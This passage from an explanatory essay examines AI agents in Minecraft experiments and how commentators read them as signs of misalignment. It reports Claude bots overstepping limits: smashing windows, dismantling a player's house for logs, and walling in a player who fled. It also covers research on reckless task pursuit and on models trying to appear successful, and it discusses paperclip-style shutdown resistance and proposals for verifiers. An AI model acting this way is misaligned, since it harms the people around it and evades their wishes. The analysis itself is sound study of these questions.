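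In another part of *Agents in Games*, ten agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol played ten running on Claude Opus 5.5 at Bed Wars, a Minecraft contest in which each side tries to destroy the other's bed. 快科技 reports that the GPT side used more aggressive and complex tactics, while the Claude side mostly defended. This suggests that the caution GPT-6.1 Sol showed in Civ50, where it hid from zombies, isn't a fixed trait. When a faulty tool stopped agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents diagnosed the problem and shared a workaround, but some of the Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up.

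## What have viewers and commentators taken the bots' behaviour to show?

In October 2024, one observer saw Claude 3.5 Sonnet's play in Mindcraft as a preview of an AI catastrophe, and another saw it as promising architecture. Most of the evidence for either view is anecdotal, with people describing a session or posting a picture but not sharing the logs that would show which prompts, commands and code produced the behaviour.

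### Gold, windows and walls

Janus, a pseudonymous AI commentator who posts on X as @repligate, gave the most alarmed account. Janus and others used Mindcraft to put two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus, on a Minecraft server. Janus then called Sonnet "the closest thing I've seen to Bostrom-style catastrophic AI misalignment". A forum user, Micael, reposted the account in *AI trying to play Minecraft*.

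The phrase refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made famous the idea that an AI could cause a disaster by pursuing a harmless-sounding goal. In his best-known example, someone gives a very capable AI the goal of making paperclips. The AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including what people need to live, even though it has nothing against them. It also resists being switched off, because that would stop it from making paperclips.

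Janus saw something similar in the way Sonnet handled requests. When the players said they needed gold, it replied, in janus's paraphrase, "Understood, now focusing on objective to maximize gold acquisition". After that they hardly ever saw it, only the holes it had dug, which janus often fell into. Sonnet wrote self-critical notes in a diary and changed its approach when something didn't work. Sometimes it brought things back to a chest in the players' house, and every time it smashed the windows to get in and out instead of using the door or breaking through a wall.

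Then the players asked Sonnet to protect them. It teleported from one player to another every few seconds, scanned for monsters and killed any it found. Janus says this worked very well. But when someone told Sonnet to protect janus in particular, it wrote a routine that also placed blocks around janus as a barrier. Janus took this for an attack and ran, but the code kept placing blocks around janus's new position.

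Opus, on the same server, was "a harmless goofball" that got carried away role-playing in the chat and often did nothing in the game. Both models used the same software, so much of the difference probably came from the models themselves. Neither was a very good helper, but Opus's chatting could do little damage.

This account is one person's recollection, with no logs, code or count of sessions. Even if every detail is accurate, some of the eeriest ones probably have mundane causes. The bots could teleport because someone had turned on cheats. Their breaking in through windows seems to come from the path-finding code, which can dig through obstacles. Glass breaks much faster than planks or stone, so a program that picks the quickest way in would choose the window every time. Janus also suspected that this was the path of least action.

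Janus was also unsettled that Sonnet replied to code output as if to a living being, with remarks like "Thanks for the stats". But command results look a lot like chat messages in Mindcraft's prompts, so Sonnet may only have been replying politely as it does to any text.

The barrier is better evidence for janus's view, because Sonnet apparently came up with it and wrote the code. The tactic was reasonable, since players often wall themselves in to survive the night. But the blocks kept coming after janus ran away. A person would have understood at once that janus didn't want this. Ordinary code was tracking janus by then, so news of the escape would have reached Sonnet only if the code reported it or janus complained in the chat, and possibly neither happened. Even so, the program Sonnet wrote included no way for janus to object.

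The comparison with Bostrom's paperclip maker is weakest on who controls the goal. Bostrom's AI has one goal and defends it, but Sonnet switched from gold to guard duty when the players asked, and janus describes no failed attempt to stop it. Like the paperclip maker, Sonnet disregarded everything the instruction left out, such as the windows, the landscape and the wishes of the player it was guarding.

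Later research supports that part of janus's worry. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving newer Claude models and reported "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. This makes it less reassuring that Sonnet was only playing a game, since a model may be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* offers a speculative explanation that differs from Bostrom's. It suggests that current models lack coherent misaligned goals and try to appear successful mostly because of a jumble of motivations that worked well in training.

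### The treehouse

The same month, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #87*, an issue of his newsletter, passed on a story with a much clearer cause. Claude Sonnet was building a treehouse on a Minecraft server and needed wood, so it called this command:

`collectBlocks("jungle_logs",15)`

The bot took apart someone's house for its jungle logs until the owner noticed and told it to stop. Mowshowitz comments that the house was made of virtual atoms that the bot could use for something else. He is alluding to a well-known line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that an AI may destroy you even if it doesn't hate you, because you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

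This anecdote also lacks a record of the session, but the command is enough to work out roughly what happened. The model chose the command, the material and the amount, but not which logs to take. Mindcraft's code found nearby blocks of the right type, moved the character to them and dug them up. Minecraft doesn't record who owns a block, and a jungle log in a wall is the same type of block as one in a tree. Mindcraft's bots also mostly play without a picture of the game, so the model probably had no information that there was a house. The text it got back would have reported some logs collected, just as if they had come from the forest.

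Most of the fault therefore lies with the command. Its developers could have made it skip logs next to doors or glass, or let players mark an area as off limits. Whoever put the bot on the server also took a risk by letting it gather materials near other people's buildings. The model deserves a little of the blame, because it could have asked where to get wood, or called `!nearbyBlocks` first and looked for signs of a building. An experienced player knows that wood on a shared server may belong to someone. But a person who had to fetch fifteen logs without being able to see might do the same damage.

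Mindcraft's bots can change much more of the world than they can perceive. A model that played through an ordinary screen would probably make fewer of the mistakes this causes, and might have noticed janus running away.

The bot apparently stopped when the owner objected, which the paperclip maker would not have done. Whether it left other people's houses alone on its next trip for wood would have been better evidence of whether it had understood the complaint or taken it as a rule about a single building.

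Mowshowitz also reports a suggestion by the philosopher Seth Lazar that, when the stakes are high enough, AI systems should have to include verifiers, or agents, that can recognise the "morally relevant features" of new situations. In the treehouse case, a verifier might have inspected the site before the bot dug anything, recognised that the logs were part of a home and blocked the command.

Mowshowitz agrees that something like this seems necessary, but thinks it "just raises further questions". He doesn't list them, but a few are apparent from the treehouse example. A verifier shown only the command would have approved it, because collecting fifteen logs is harmless in itself. To catch the problem, the verifier would need a better view of the world than the bot had. It would also need a way to determine which features matter, since an abandoned hut and a friend's house can be made of identical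 blocks. And if the verifier is itself a language model, it may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

One participant in an online discussion, prompted by the stories about the treehouse and the walls, proposed a Minecraft test of alignment. Unlike in chess, where playing well just means winning, an AI in Minecraft could be very good at finding gold and still ruin the server for everyone else. The participant suggested training an agent only on definite objectives, such as filling a chest with gold, and then seeing whether it respects people's treehouses without having been taught to.

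Others in the discussion pointed out that models know Minecraft is a game, where being a bit of a jerk can be acceptable. Models were also probably trained on plenty of text about good and bad manners on Minecraft servers. A model could therefore pass and still misjudge a situation new to it, though it would be hard to trust anywhere else if it failed.

### Impressive, fun or cheating

Tom's Guide drew a much more optimistic conclusion from the domed mansion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet built for Adonis Singh through Mindcraft. The magazine admired its arches, lighting, contrasting colours, symmetry and interior detail. Nobody had specifically trained the model to build in Minecraft, so the magazine took the mansion as a sign of creativity and reasoning, and suggested that future models' designs might have real-world uses.

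However, a model can be well prepared without special training. The internet has many descriptions of mansions and guides to building them in Minecraft, and much of this was probably in Claude's training data. Some of the most impressive features are also easy to produce with code. A dome is tedious to build by hand because the player has to work out a different ring of blocks for each layer, but a program can build one with a short loop that places a block wherever the distance from the centre is within half a block of the chosen radius.

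Singh had asked for a "massive mansion step by step", and reported that the computer nearly crashed. Singh therefore chose the size and the method, but Claude apparently chose the domes and the colours. This creativity was modest, since Claude was combining familiar parts, but Singh didn't have to specify those parts.

Some people treated these builds as a measure of how good a model was. Gold's *Sonnet Showdown in Minecraft* reproduces a post on X by the user adi, who had the old and new versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet compete at building and called this "the only reliable benchmark". Adi was probably at least half joking. Two pictures side by side are easier to grasp than a table of test scores, but you can't tell from a single pair whether the better build was typical or lucky.

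Most participants in *AI agents build various things in minecraft*, the OpenAI forum thread about Robinson's 2024 building video, were entertained. One called it "really impressive". Another thought Minecraft players would regard it as cheating, and pasted in an old internet joke, a solemn lecture on the hollow victory of a player who took a shortcut. The critic argued that people play games for fun, so having an AI play for you makes little sense. Someone replied that Robinson only wanted to see how the bots did, not to replace playing. The critic looked at his other videos and conceded the point.

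Someone in the thread also suggested connecting the bots to Litematica, a Minecraft mod for working from saved building plans. This might produce better buildings, but it would be a worse test of the models, because the designs could come from somebody else.

Nobody in the thread seems to have found the bots frightening. One participant planned to give GPT "complete control over everything" in an old edition of Minecraft for the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The only warning that followed was that the edition was outdated.

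### The "AI civilisation"

The most ambitious claims about AI agents in Minecraft concern Project Sid, Altera's separate system of up to 1,000 agents. In the launch video, Altera's chief executive Robert Yang, a neuroscientist formerly at MIT, called it "the first-ever agent civilization". According to Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?*, the video featured a priest who traded more than anyone else because he bribed townsfolk to convert to his religion, which involved the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The narrator said the agents had collected 32% of all the items in Minecraft, five times more than anyone had reported for a single agent.

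Journalists described this as a society that had formed by itself. Tom's Guide wrote that each agent had "total autonomy". BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* describes agents that worried about missing members, lit paths to help them get home, and persuaded a farmer who wanted to go on adventures to keep feeding the group instead. Schwartz's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft* quotes Altera's researchers, who listed specialised roles, changing collective rules and "cultural and religious transmission" as preliminary signs of progress towards AI civilisations.

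The agents had more help than these stories suggest. Altera's researchers chose the religion and started some agents off as priests who were keen to convert the others. The researchers also introduced the taxes, along with agents whose job was to influence opinion about them. The agents determined what happened next, such as how far the religion spread and whom it reached. That is worth studying, but it is a much smaller result than founding a religion.

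Altera's paper *Project Sid* (2024) also reports that agents of this kind often get stuck repeating the same actions or build one error on another. For example, an agent playing a villager may answer "a bagel" when asked what it is eating, even though it isn't eating anything. The answer then goes into its later prompts, so the agent falsely concludes that it no longer needs food. In a group, one agent can pass such an error to the next. The researchers describe these problems to explain why they built a more elaborate scaffold, so the passage isn't evidence that their final system failed in this way.

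The bagel is also relevant to a more philosophical claim. The Transmitter (2025), a neuroscience news site, published an interview in which Kevin Mitchell, a scientist who writes about agency, suggested to Yang that success in this field must show up in behaviour. Yang agreed that behaviour was important. The Transmitter enthusiastically described the agents as beings that "can think" and whose words have meaning because they refer to things in the game, so that if one agent asks another for a pickaxe, both know what a pickaxe is.

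This is plausible for a pickaxe that one agent hands to another, since the game confirms the exchange. The bagel shows that the same agents can talk fluently about things that don't exist. To tell whether agents are trading or only talking about trade, someone has to compare the chat with the inventories. This is harder with religion, because Minecraft has no rules for it and nothing in the game changes when an agent converts. A Slashdot reader complained similarly that the whole thing was "a lot of random stuff expressed via Minecraft".

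A 2026 video from the YouTube channel Species took the civilisation story much further, presenting such experiments as a first glimpse of a new species that was starting to think for itself and could soon cause human extinction. Social Discovery's directory entry for Species notes the channel's strong emphasis on worst-case scenarios.

Viewers in one online discussion were scathing, and several objected that the agents were following directives they had already been given. One thought the video made too much of behaviour that nobody had explicitly requested, and compared this to being amazed when a calculator works out 20 times 10. Someone else answered that neurons also just turn inputs into outputs, so by that standard people aren't intelligent either. That reply seems right, and the objection about directives is stronger. Another viewer proposed a better experiment, which was to add two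 or three agents whose instructions never mentioned taxes and see whether this bothered the agents being taxed.

The same viewer pointed out that characters in *Dwarf Fortress*, a game that uses no language models, also make friends and enemies, hold parties and have children. Lifelike social behaviour can evidently come from quite simple rules. *Life-Shaped Behavior Without Consciousness* (2026), a philosophy paper, makes a related argument about a Minecraft society whose agents seem to go to work and form companies. It accepts that the behaviour is lifelike, but concludes that the agents meet none of its eight conditions for "lived agency", which include continuity over time, the ability to refuse, and something to lose. Readers who think the right behaviour is enough for a mind will reject these conditions. Even if the paper is correct, it doesn't answer the extinction claim, because agents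 with no inner life could still cause harm.

A more practical objection came up in a discussion of AI Village, a public experiment in which agents work together on computers. Shaastra, an Indian science magazine, says the British non-profit AI Digest runs it, and describes 15 agents there testing a video game they had made. One participant in the discussion, apparently a member of the AI Village team, said that reports about Altera's agents greatly exaggerated their abilities. According to this person, the agents took very high-level actions through a scaffold and looked very incapable on film. The participant was recalling footage from months earlier and defending a rival kind of demonstration, but the point about the scaffold can easily be checked against Altera's paper, which describes separate modules for such things as memory, goals and social awareness.

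The scaffold objection also applies to Mindcraft whenever a bot uses ready-made commands. The bot that tore down the house decided only to collect fifteen logs, and ready-made code did the rest. The objection applies less to Singh's mansion or the barrier around janus, where the model seems to have written the code itself. The complaint about directives fits Robinson's "Good and Evil" experiment, since he chose both the kind aim and the cruel one. But he never claimed to have found a civilisation, and he is open about the bots' incompetence.
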